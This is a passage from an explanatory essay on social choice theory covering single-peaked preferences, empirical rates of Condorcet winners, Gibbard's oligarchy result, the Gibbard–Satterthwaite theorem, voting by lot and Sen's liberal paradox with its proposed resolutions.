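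But the Borda count would get this case wrong. The second woman ranks cutting the baby between her best and worst outcomes, so her ballot puts her two points ahead of the first woman. The first woman's ballot puts herself only one point ahead, so the second woman wins the baby by 3 points to 2. Solomon relied on what the third option was, which the Borda count ignores. Pearce's argument shows that we need some of the information that independence excludes, but not how to use it.

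Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence in a different way, without counting positions. They prove that their weaker condition and five widely accepted ones single out a method based on majority comparisons. So giving up independence doesn't settle the argument between Borda and Condorcet. The case for using a third option as evidence is strong when we are judging how well people's lives would go and have only rankings, because an evaluator gains nothing by adding options to change the result. The risk of such manipulation is much greater in an election, where rivals choose which candidates to put forward.

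### Restricting the profiles

Another way out is to stop requiring a rule that works for every profile. Suppose Megan, Joe and Nick have to choose a low, medium or high budget for their club:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | Low | Medium | High |
| Joe | Medium | High | Low |
| Nick | High | Medium | Low |

Medium and high each beat low with votes from Joe and Nick, and medium beats high with votes from Megan and Joe. The group's ranking is medium, high, low, with no cycle.

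These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning we can put the options in a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always produces an ordering. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites. Here the median voter is Joe.

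The median voter's favourite budget beats any lower one, because the median voter and everyone whose favourite is higher prefer it, and together they form a majority. It beats any higher budget for the same reason. So in any set of three options, one beats the other two, and the three can't form a cycle.

A single unusual voter can bring the cycle back. Suppose Nick thinks the club should do things properly or not at all, so he ranks high first, low second and medium third. Low now beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low. With three options, single-peakedness requires at least one option that nobody ranks last, and Nick's new ranking leaves none. Sen found a more general condition that also prevents cycles. It requires that, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks last, or one that nobody ranks in the middle.

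An even number of voters causes a smaller problem. If Megan ranks the budgets medium, high, low and Joe ranks them low, medium, high, their preferences are single-peaked. High ties with low and low ties with medium, but both people prefer medium to high, so the group's ranking isn't transitive. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter, an extra ballot that stays the same whatever the real voters prefer, to make the number of voters odd again.

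Selfish preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose the three friends are dividing nine slices of pie, and each cares only about their own share. They consider three possible divisions among Megan, Joe and Nick, in that order: 4, 5 and 0 slices; 5, 0 and 4; or 0, 4 and 5. Megan and Nick prefer the second division to the first, Joe and Nick prefer the third to the second, and Megan and Joe prefer the first to the third.

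Some political theorists hope that discussion can make preferences single-peaked by helping people agree on what the choice is about, even if they disagree about the answer. Christian List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after organised public deliberations and found some support for this. But a group can't guarantee that discussion will work, so its constitution still has to specify what happens if there is a cycle.

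### How often elections lack a majority winner

How much this matters depends partly on how often real preferences cause trouble. Todd and Volić looked for majority winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections or polls | Share without a majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 0.4% (2 elections) |
| Scottish councils, 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1.3% (14 elections) |
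| Australian states and mayors, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 26% |

The American collection consists of 510 elections for public office and 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association. In a separate count, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found a similar rate, with no majority winner in 13 of 1,171 elections.

Both American exceptions were close. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won under instant-runoff voting, but *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out that one could argue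 for Manigo because she beat Hutchinson.

The online polls look very different, partly because they are small. Those with a majority winner had an average of 33 voters and 9 options. Ties are common in groups of that size, and a tie can leave a poll without a majority winner even if there is no cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a majority winner in 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. Random rankings would produce the opposite pattern, so real preferences seem to be far from random.

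How often one option beats all others also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mix of rankings, including votes and sports results. One option beat all others in 86 per cent of cases overall, but in only 37 per cent of rankings of cities. In a further 28 per cent, the best city tied with at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to some other city. People can judge cities by climate, cost, jobs and much else, so there is no obvious line along which preferences would be single-peaked. In politics there often is such a line. Edward Foley and Maskin, writing for the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, argue that voters' preferences largely line up from left to right, and that this is why nearly all real elections have a majority winner.

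These figures count only elections without a majority winner, so they leave out cycles among lower-placed candidates, which also violate the ordering condition. They also come from places that collect ranked ballots. Arrow saw his example of a cycle in a legislature, and legislatures rarely collect such ballots. Holliday and Pacuit say that we don't yet know how common cycles are. But for public elections with ranked ballots, the evidence is fairly consistent that about one in a hundred lacks a majority winner.

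### Does society need a ranking?

Buchanan's objection to the ordering condition would apply even if cycles were common. A person with circular preferences may be confused, but a group is not a person. Megan, Joe and Nick each know what they want, and the cycle merely reflects their disagreement. On this view, Arrow's theorem shows that groups lack a property we had no reason to expect them to have.

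Arrow replied that without a transitive ranking, a group's choice can depend on the path it takes, as the friends' choice of holiday did. Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973 for groups that split a long list of options into shorter lists, choose from each, and then choose among the winners.

This reply doesn't require us to think of society as a person. The complaint is that whoever draws up the agenda can determine the result, which is unfair to the other members. But this is a weaker reason than Arrow's original one, because a group could deal with the unfairness by choosing its agenda by lot, and a group that needs only one decision may not need a full ranking. A full ranking is much more useful to a government comparing many policies over many years than to three friends planning one holiday.

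The economist Ian Little raised a different objection in 1952. He said that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new social ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Paul Samuelson argued similarly that a society faces only one profile, its own. Independence restricts how social rankings may differ between profiles, so on this view it has nothing to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can accept Little's point and still want a rule that handles many profiles, provided we drop the requirements that link one profile to another. In Arrow's theorem, that means dropping independence.

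In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with a neutrality condition, which requires society to rank *x* and *y* in the same way as *z* and *w* if people divide over both pairs in the same way. This is hard to accept when the options are distributions of wealth. Suppose a transfer would take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul favours it and Peter opposes it, whichever of them is richer. By neutrality, if society approves of the transfer when Peter is rich, it must also approve when he is poor. Samuelson ridiculed the condition with a similar example about chocolates.

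### Giving everyone a veto

Plott also showed that a group can avoid path dependence without a fully transitive ranking. Transitive *strict* preference is enough, meaning that if the group prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it must prefer *a* to *c*. Ties need not be transitive, so *a* can tie with *b*, and *b* with *c*, even though the group prefers *a* to *c*.

Sen proved in 1969 that this slightly weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. Under one rule that meets them all, society prefers *x* to *y* if everyone does, and otherwise ranks *y* at least as high as *x*. When the three friends disagree about their holiday in the usual way, all three destinations tie. Sen warned that people would not find his rule attractive.

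Allan Gibbard showed in the same year that every such rule has a similar defect. There is always a group of people, the *oligarchs*, such that if all of them prefer *x* to *y*, so does society. Each oligarch also has a veto, meaning that if even one of them prefers *x* to *y*, society can't prefer *y* to *x*.

We can see why by going back to decisive groups. The proof that power over one pair spreads to every pair used only strict preferences, so it still works. The proof that decisive groups can always shrink relied on the transitivity of ties, so it fails. But we can show that if two groups are decisive, the people who belong to both are decisive too. Take this profile:

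| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both groups | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Members of the first group only | *z* | *x* | *y* |
| Members of the second group only | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| Everyone else | *z* | *y* | *x* |

Society prefers *x* to *y* because everyone in the first group does, and *y* to *z* because everyone in the second group does. It therefore prefers *x* to *z*, although only the people in both groups do. Those people are almost decisive over (*x*, *z*), and so decisive over every pair. At least one person must belong to both groups, because otherwise society would prefer *x* to *z* when everyone preferred *z* to *x*, which violates the Pareto condition.

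If the number of people is finite, we can keep taking overlaps of decisive groups until we reach a smallest one, which lies inside every other. Suppose Megan belongs to it and prefers *x* to *y*, but society prefers *y* to *x*. If nobody is indifferent, the people who agree with society are almost decisive over (*y*, *x*), and therefore decisive. But Megan isn't among them, which is impossible because she belongs to every decisive group. So society can't prefer *y* to *x*.

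An oligarchy of one person is a dictatorship. If the rule treats everyone alike, the oligarchs must be the whole population, and a single objector can block any social preference. Gibbard called these arrangements "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to stop its proceedings. In practice, a group that reaches a tie may carry on as before, in which case the veto favours whoever prefers the status quo.

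Allowing society to leave some options unranked has much the same effect. If society ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it, the ranking is transitive, but it leaves out every pair of options that people disagree about.

### Riker and Mackie on democracy

Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that there is no popular will for an election to reveal. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that this argument confuses two meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the American presidential election of 2000. Independence requires us to ignore voters' opinions of everyone else when we judge whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. That seems right for Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was a candidate, so he was relevant in the ordinary sense, and voters' opinions of him were as easy to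 observe as their opinions of Bush and Gore. If a rule may use those opinions, Arrow's theorem doesn't show that it must fail to express the popular will.

Mackie's reply removes the support that Riker drew from the theorem, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Once we drop independence, many rules become available, and they can choose different winners from the same ballots. A defender of democracy has to say which rule expresses the popular will. A candidate who beats every rival one against one has a strong claim to be the people's choice, and nearly every public election in those collections of election data had such a candidate. But a voting rule may not elect that candidate. In Burlington, Vermont, in 2009, a majority of voters preferred Andy Montroll to each of his rivals for mayor, but under instant-runoff voting the city elected Bob Kiss.

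## Can people gain by misreporting their preferences?

A rule that violates independence lets a third option affect how two others compare, and voters can exploit this. In the example of the five friends, the Borda count put Belize ahead of Acapulco by 7 points to 6, with 2 for Cape Cod. Three of the friends rank Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third. If one of them falsely ranks Cape Cod second and Belize last, Belize drops to 6 points, level with Acapulco, and Cape Cod rises to 3. Acapulco then wins if the friends break ties alphabetically. If two of the three misreport in this way, Acapulco wins outright, with 6 points to Belize's 5.

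A voter *manipulates* a rule by casting a false ballot that produces a winner they truly prefer to the one their honest ballot would have. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can do this on any profile.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that the problem extends far beyond the Borda count. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If such a rule accepts every profile of preferences and can elect any of three or more options, then either someone can manipulate it or it has a dictator, a person who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

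A dictatorship is trivially strategy-proof, because the dictator gets what they want by asking for it and nobody else's ballot matters. Majority voting between two options is also strategy-proof, since a false ballot can only help the option the voter likes less.

Voters also can't gain by misreporting when preferences are single-peaked and the group adopts the median voter's favourite. In the club whose members favour a low, medium and high budget, the medium budget wins. Megan, who wants a low budget, can't pull the median down because she is already below it. If she pretends to want a high budget, the median moves up, which is worse for her. Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind in 1980. Vincent Conitzer and Toby Walsh, in the handbook by Brandt and colleagues, note that a group can't get the same guarantee by rejecting every ballot that isn't single-peaked, because this would force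 some voters to misreport.

### How the theorem follows from Arrow's

Gibbard derived his result from Arrow's theorem. *Two Proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Schmeidler and Sonnenschein, 1978) gives one proof that relies on Arrow's theorem and a new one that does not. *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (Svensson and Reffgen, 2014) proves the result for two voters, then extends it to larger groups by induction.

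The proof that uses Arrow's theorem builds a social ranking from a strategy-proof rule, then shows that the ranking meets Arrow's conditions. For simplicity, we assume that ballots contain no ties and that every option can win on some profile.

1. *A winner keeps winning unless something overtakes it.* Suppose *x* wins, and one voter then hands in a new ballot on which everything that was below *x* is still below *x*. If *y* now won instead, someone could manipulate the rule. If *y* was above *x* on the old ballot, a voter with those preferences would gain by handing in the new one. If *y* was below *x* on the old ballot, it is below *x* on the new one too, and a voter who truly held the new preferences would gain by handing in the old ballot. So *x* must still win, and the same holds if several voters change their ballots in this way.
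2. *We can use the rule to compare any two options.* To compare *x* and *y*, everyone moves both to the top of their ballot, keeping the order between them, and we see which wins. No third option *z* can win. If it did, it would still win after everyone moved *x* into first place, because *z* is below both options throughout. But *x* must win when everyone puts it first, since it wins on some profile and moving it up cannot make it lose.
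3. *These comparisons meet Arrow's conditions.* If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is first on every ballot and wins, as the Pareto condition requires. Rearranging the options below the top two changes nothing, so independence holds. For transitivity, everyone moves three options to the top. One of the three wins, and it still wins if everyone moves either of the others down to third place. It therefore beats both, and the three cannot form a cycle.
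4. *The ranking's dictator is also the rule's dictator.* By Arrow's theorem, the ranking has a dictator. The option that the rule elects on the original ballots must come top of the ranking, because it keeps winning when everyone moves it and any rival to the top. So the winner is always the dictator's favourite.

The Borda count fails at the first step of this argument. Acapulco wins with the false ballot. When the friend swaps Belize and Cape Cod back, no option moves above Acapulco on any ballot, but Belize wins.

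Independence follows from strategy-proofness, so the theorem doesn't have to assume it. Schmeidler and Sonnenschein consider this an attractive new way of viewing Arrow's result. The derivation also gives independence some of the defence it lacked, but only for people who think preventing manipulation is very important.

### How hard it is to manipulate an election

The theorem shows that on some profile a voter can gain by casting a false ballot, but finding that ballot can be hard. The friend who put Belize last had to know that Belize was only a point ahead, and voters in a public election rarely know that much.

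Voters may also be unable to work out which false ballot would help them. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is for a voter who knows everyone else's ballots to work out whether their own can make a chosen candidate win. Under the Borda count this is easy. The voter ranks the chosen candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the chosen one. Under instant-runoff voting the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that for every known method that solves all cases, the computing time can grow extremely fast as candidates are added. The problem is also NP-hard under the Borda count when just two voters coordinate their false ballots.

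The difficulty of computing a successful manipulation is weak protection. With three candidates, a voter has only six possible ballots and can try them all. A problem that is hard in the worst case may also be easy in most cases. Walsh found that a computer could often work out quickly how to manipulate an instant-runoff election, even with hundreds of candidates. A fast method also exists for groups manipulating the Borda count, and it requires at most one more person than the minimum needed.

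The size of the electorate is a more serious obstacle. Lirong Xia and Conitzer showed that for a very large class of rules, and under certain assumptions about how votes are distributed, the critical size for a group of manipulators is roughly the square root of the number of voters. Much smaller groups can almost never change the result, and much larger ones almost always can. In a city with a million voters, the critical size is roughly a thousand, so a single manipulator would almost never succeed, but a well-organised party might.

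### Is it wrong?

In the holiday example, the false ballot seems to do little harm. Acapulco is the majority winner, so because one friend misreported, the group went where most of them wanted to go.

The result is worse if everyone misreports. Suppose the three friends who want Acapulco all put Belize last. The other two, whose favourite is Belize, expect this, so they put Cape Cod first, Belize second and Acapulco third to keep Acapulco from winning. Cape Cod now wins with 7 points to Acapulco's 6 and Belize's 2, although all five friends prefer Belize to Cape Cod.

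Conitzer and Walsh describe several other harms. If voters desert a candidate because they think she can't win, nobody learns how popular she really was, which makes it harder to find good candidates next time. People who know less about the state of the race cast less effective votes. And voters put effort into tactics that could have gone into something useful.

Economists have another reason to prefer honest procedures, known as the revelation principle. Roughly, if strategic behaviour under some procedure leads to a good outcome, we can design a second procedure that reaches the same outcome when people report their preferences honestly, by applying the strategies they would have used. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns strategy-proof rules, under which honesty is each person's best policy whatever the others do. The revelation principle guarantees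 only that honesty is best on average, given what each person expects of the others.

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some manipulation is unobjectionable. The encyclopedia entry *Social Choice Theory* explains that they call manipulation "sincere" when a voter backs a compromise candidate she prefers to the likely winner. Supporters of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in 2000 to keep out George W. Bush did this. Plurality rule allows only sincere manipulation. The friend who moved Cape Cod above Belize was not sincere in this sense, because he gave points to a place he did not want to visit.

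But even he may not have done anything wrong. If all five friends know the rule and treat the vote as a contest, his ballot deceives nobody, any more than a bluff does in poker. It would be different if the group had asked for his opinion. If a doctor on a panel that ranks patients by medical need puts a rival's patient last to help her own, she gives her colleagues false evidence about something they are trying to get right.

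### Choosing by lot

Some rules allow ties without specifying how to break them. Gibbard argued that we can't tell whether people can manipulate such a rule until we know how the group will break the tie. If the group uses chance, a ballot affects the probability of each outcome. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, therefore studied rules that turn a profile into a lottery over the options. A voter manipulates one of these rules if a false ballot leads to a lottery with higher expected utility, measured by the voter's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

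Some rules that use chance are strategy-proof. Under *random dictatorship*, everyone puts a ballot in a hat, someone draws one, and the group adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter who cast it gets whatever it ranks first, so no one has a reason to lie. Another strategy-proof rule is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

Gibbard proved that no strategy-proof rule does much better. If ballots contain no ties, every strategy-proof rule amounts to a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either ignores all ballots but one or allows only two options to win. A rule that draws two options at random may leave the group choosing between Belize and Cape Cod when everyone prefers Acapulco to both. With three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that never adopt an option when everyone prefers another are lotteries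 over dictators.

Random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. Suppose Megan ranks Acapulco first, Belize second and Cape Cod third, Joe ranks them in the opposite order, and each assigns a utility of 1 to their first choice, 0.9 to Belize and 0 to their last choice. Drawing a ballot gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Both would rather go to Belize for certain, but it can't be chosen because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard also showed that an outright dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would exchange for another.

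Gibbard called all these lotteries "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, while Conitzer and Walsh describe some of them as perhaps not entirely unreasonable. How reasonable they are depends largely on the decision. Under random dictatorship, an option that is the favourite of 30 per cent of voters has a 30 per cent chance of winning. A club that uses it every week to choose a restaurant will sometimes go where the minority wants, but a country that used it once to choose a president might get one with hardly any support.

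Gottinger and Leinfellner's collection, published a year after Gibbard's paper, shows how much interest the subject attracted at the time. It includes a chapter called *Acceptable Social Choice Lotteries*. In another chapter, *Nice Decision Schemes*, Barbera (1978) treats a social decision procedure as a rule that takes everyone's preferences and returns a criterion for choosing among the options, which can be a lottery.

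In his chapter *Social Choice Theory*, Peterson raises a more basic objection to choosing by lot. He argues that the fall of a die doesn't explain why one destination is better than another. This is a good objection to using a die to produce social rankings, since a ranking is supposed to show which options are better, but it is much weaker against someone who just wants a fair way to choose.

Given the friends' original ballots, a fair rule that chooses one destination must give each a one-in-three chance. If we replace Acapulco with Belize, Belize with Cape Cod and Cape Cod with Acapulco on every ballot, Megan's ballot becomes Joe's, Joe's becomes Nick's and Nick's becomes Megan's. The group still has the same three ballots, so a rule that treats all people alike and all destinations alike must give each destination the same chance. The same problem arises when two people disagree about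 two options. Felix Brandt notes in a survey of choice by lot that Moulin worked out exactly which numbers of people and options allow a rule to treat all people alike and all options alike without using chance.

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), Peter Stone treats what Peterson complains about as a point in favour of lotteries. He thinks the purpose of a lottery is to keep all reasons, good and bad, out of a decision, which protects it from favouritism and corruption. This is worth doing only when the good reasons can't settle the choice. If Megan can't afford the flight to Acapulco, the friends should take that into account before they roll a die. If they still have a three-way tie after weighing everything that matters, alphabetical order is no better a reason for choosing a destination than the roll of a die, and it favours Acapulco every year. Whether expected utility theory can make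 sense of this kind of fairness is a further question.

People are nonetheless reluctant to draw lots. Jon Elster remarked in his Tanner Lectures that most people regard decision by lottery as a curiosity. In *The acceptability of lotteries in allocation problems*, Bouacida and Foucart (2020) ran two experiments in which most participants did not choose a lottery if they could find a way to see the alternative as non-random. They also found that they could design a procedure that had the same payoffs as the lottery but was more acceptable to people. They suggest that this helps explain why institutions so often rely on obscure criteria where a lottery would be simpler and more efficient.

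## Can a group respect both individual rights and unanimous preferences?

Most people think that some matters are for one person to decide alone. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered someone who would rather have pink walls at home than white ones. A liberal society should let her have pink walls, even if most of her neighbours would prefer white. Majority voting is often criticised for ignoring such claims, but Sen showed that the Pareto condition can also conflict with them, even though it applies only when everybody agrees.

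### Sen's theorem

*Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of options, meaning that society adopts that person's preference between the two, whichever option they prefer. This is Peterson's version, as given in Osborne's slides, *Social Choice Theory*. Sen's theorem, which many writers call the liberal paradox, is that no social welfare function meets minimal liberalism, the Pareto condition and the ordering condition together.

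Minimal liberalism is far weaker than anything a liberal would settle for. It requires only that at least two people each control one pair of options, such as whether her walls are pink or white. The pair doesn't have to concern her own life.

Sen's theorem does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so rules that give up that condition, such as the Borda count, do not avoid the result. If the theorem did assume independence, the result would follow immediately from Arrow's proof, because both people would be dictators, and a society can't have two.

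### The prude and the lewd reader

Sen's example concerns two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of an indecent book.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude would most like no one to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or no one does.

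1. Prude would rather no one read the book than read it himself. That is his decision, so society prefers no one reading it to Prude reading it.
2. Lewd would rather read the book than have no one read it. That is his decision, so society prefers Lewd reading it to no one reading it.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition society does too.

These three preferences form a cycle. Whichever of the three things happens, society prefers one of the others.

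Sen had escaped Arrow's theorem by allowing ties to be intransitive, but that doesn't help here, because the cycle contains no ties. Measuring how strongly the two men feel wouldn't help either, because minimal liberalism and the Pareto condition apply however weak a preference is.

The cycle depends on each man caring more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If Prude would rather let Lewd read the book than read it himself, the two men would disagree about every pair of options, and society could rank Lewd reading first, no one reading second and Prude reading third. But the ordering condition requires a rule that works for every profile, including those in which people are nosy.

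### The general proof

Suppose Megan and Joe are each decisive over a pair of options. The same conflict arises whether their pairs share two options, one, or none.

Megan and Joe could both be decisive over the same two options, *a* and *b*. If she prefers *a* and he prefers *b*, society must prefer each option to the other, which is impossible.

If the two pairs have one option in common, Megan is decisive over *a* and *b*, and Joe over *a* and *d*. Megan ranks the options *a*, *b*, *d*, Joe ranks them *b*, *d*, *a*, and everyone else prefers *b* to *d*. Society prefers *a* to *b* because Megan does, *b* to *d* because everyone does, and *d* to *a* because Joe does. This is the example of the book, with Megan as Prude, Joe as Lewd and *a* as the option in which no one reads the book.

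Suppose Megan is decisive over *a* and *b*, and Joe over *c* and *d*, so their pairs have no options in common. Megan ranks the options *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and Joe ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Everyone else prefers *d* to *a* and *b* to *c*. Society then prefers *a* to *b* because Megan does, *b* to *c* because everyone does, *c* to *d* because Joe does, and *d* to *a* because everyone does, so its preferences form a cycle.

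In each case we could choose preferences that close the circle, because each person's power works in both directions.

### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Sen had misdescribed rights by treating them as powers to fix how society ranks two options. In Nozick's view, people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and a social ranking can guide only the choices that remain. If someone with a right to live in New York or Massachusetts chooses Massachusetts, society can no longer choose options in which that person lives in New York. Society could rank all the options beforehand, but it would still have to choose the highest-ranked one that nobody's exercise of their rights had excluded.

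In the book example, Prude decides not to read the book, which excludes the option of his reading it. Lewd decides to read it, which excludes the option of no one reading it. Lewd therefore reads the book, and there is no cycle, because rights no longer contribute to the social ranking. But both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead. Society may rank that option higher, as the Pareto condition requires, but it can't act on the ranking because Prude has excluded the option.

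Nozick avoids the contradiction by giving up the Pareto condition as a guide to what society should choose, which is less a refutation of Sen than a choice of which condition to drop. He thought the alternative was worse. If people could exercise their rights only within the top-ranked option, society would have to stop them from turning that option into another. He concluded that a society can maintain a chosen pattern of outcomes only by continually interfering with what people do.

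Nozick also assumed that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time, which isn't true when two people both want the only copy of a book. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that Sen's example is an allocation problem, in which a planner must give one indivisible object to one of several people. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue in *The Construction of Rights* (2003) that rights often clash. They observe that one person's free speech may have to give way to another's privacy, but deny that this means we have no such rights. If they are correct, we can't always let everyone exercise their rights and then see which options are left.

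### Giving up a right by agreement

Gibbard proposed a different solution in 1974. On his account, a person's right lapses if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights or a unanimous preference, to something they like no better than what they were trying to avoid. Prude wants to use his right to keep the book unread. But if he refuses to read it, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the result Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read the book himself. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because the alternative to his reading the book is that no one does, and he ranks that last. Society can then rank Prude reading first, Lewd reading second and no one reading third.

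Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which the two men make this bargain and agree that only Prude will read the book. The passage calls this their joint first preference, which isn't quite right, since Prude would still prefer that nobody read it.

Gibbard gave a more appealing example. Angelina wants to marry Edwin, but would settle for the judge rather than stay single. Edwin would like them both to stay single, but would marry Angelina rather than see her marry the judge. The judge wants whatever Angelina wants. Edwin's preferences have the same structure as Prude's, and Angelina's the same as Lewd's. Edwin has a right to stay single, but if he uses it, Angelina will marry the judge. If he proposes to her instead, no one seems to have violated his rights.

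The proposal is more troubling when nobody has agreed to a bargain. Under Gibbard's rule, Prude's right lapses because of what he prefers, whether or not he consents. Prude might think that his choice of what to read should not be traded, and refuse the bargain even though he would like its result. A bargain is also hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would prefer not to read it, so someone would have to supervise his reading to make sure he kept his word.

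Julian Blau suggested in 1975 that rights should lapse when people are "meddlesome", meaning that they care more about the other person's affairs than about their own. Both men are meddlesome in this sense. Prude ranks the options that Lewd controls first and third, and the options that he himself controls first and second, so his preference about Lewd's reading spans his preference about his own. The same is true of Lewd's preference about Prude's reading. Under Blau's proposal both men lose their rights, so nothing conflicts with their unanimous preference and the cycle disappears. But one person's protection then depends partly on whether other people are meddlesome.

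In *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, part of Gottinger and Leinfellner's collection, Ferejohn (1978) replies to Gibbard's and Blau's proposals. Like them, he weakens the notion of a right so that a society can give rights to many people without violating the Pareto condition. He finds several ways to do this, and argues that our intuitions about rights in practical cases don't necessarily favour Gibbard's version or Blau's. He writes that his own proposals also have defects, and that we have to judge "which deficiencies are the least incapacitating".

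### Preferences that people don't want to count

Sen preferred to keep the rights and limit the Pareto condition. In 1976 he suggested that people who respect the rights of others may not want all their own preferences to count. Lewd might like the idea of Prude reading the book but not want society to act on that preference, because he thinks Prude's reading is none of his business. Once we set aside his preference for Prude reading the book over reading it himself, no unanimous preference remains. The two rights then give a consistent ranking, with Lewd reading first, no one reading second and Prude reading third. Restraint by either Lewd or Prude is enough to produce this result.

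Sen's proposal therefore gives the book to Lewd, while Gibbard's gives it to Prude. Both men prefer Gibbard's result, but largely because each cares about what the other reads, so Sen's proposal seems reasonable here. It is less attractive in the case of Edwin and Angelina. If Edwin decides that his jealousy shouldn't count, Angelina marries the judge, although she and Edwin would both rather she married Edwin.

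Sen's solution also depends on someone being willing to set aside some of his preferences. If both men want all their preferences to count, the cycle returns. Society could still disregard the nosy preferences, but that would overrule the people who hold them, and whether it should do so as a general policy is a larger question.

### Rights as permitted actions

Nozick's idea led to an account of rights that doesn't use social rankings. Suzumura traces it from Nozick through Peter Gärdenfors in 1981 and Robert Sugden in 1985 to his own work with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik. The account uses *game forms*, which specify the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game.

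On this account, a right makes some actions permissible for its holder and some actions impermissible for other people. For example, a right to choose one's religion permits a person to practise any of several religions and forbids others to punish her for it. As long as nobody does anything impermissible, nobody has violated a right, whatever the outcome.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1991), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of a right. In their counterexample, which Pattanaik and Xu retell, two people each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. We can call them Megan and Joe. Megan wants their shirts to match, and Joe wants them to differ:

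| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | Both white | Both blue | Megan white, Joe blue | Megan blue, Joe white |
| Joe | Megan white, Joe blue | Megan blue, Joe white | Both white | Both blue |

Megan and Joe dress separately, and neither knows what the other prefers. Suppose they are both cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is better. If Megan wears white, the worst she can get is her third choice, and if she wears blue, it is her fourth. The same is true of Joe, so both wear white. But Joe would have preferred to wear blue while Megan wore white. If he is decisive over those two options, society has violated his right by letting them both wear white, even though he picked his own shirt and nobody interfered.

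The problem is that Joe can choose his shirt but not the outcome, which also depends on Megan's choice. If Megan owned only a white shirt and Joe knew it, his choice of shirt would be a choice between two outcomes, and he would get the one he preferred. Sen's definition requires Joe's preference between those two outcomes to prevail even when Megan has a choice too.

Free choice can also lead to different outcomes from the same preferences. If Megan and Joe were optimistic instead of cautious, each would choose the shirt that could lead to their favourite result, so Megan would wear white and Joe would wear blue. A rule that takes only preferences as its input can't allow for this difference.

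The same two rankings show that rights in Sen's sense can conflict even without the Pareto condition, as Gibbard found in 1974. Suppose each person is decisive over every pair of options that differ only in the colour of their own shirt. Society then has these preferences:

- both in white over Megan in blue and Joe in white, because of Megan's right;
- Megan in blue and Joe in white over both in blue, because of Joe's right;
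- both in blue over Megan in white and Joe in blue, because of Megan's right;
- Megan in white and Joe in blue over both in white, because of Joe's right.

This is another cycle, but there is no conflict if rights are defined as permitted actions, because each person can put on a shirt. In an abstract on the University of Warwick's website, however, Peter Hammond concludes that a society can respect all rights only in exceptional cases, and he applies this conclusion to outcomes that people reach by playing a game as well.

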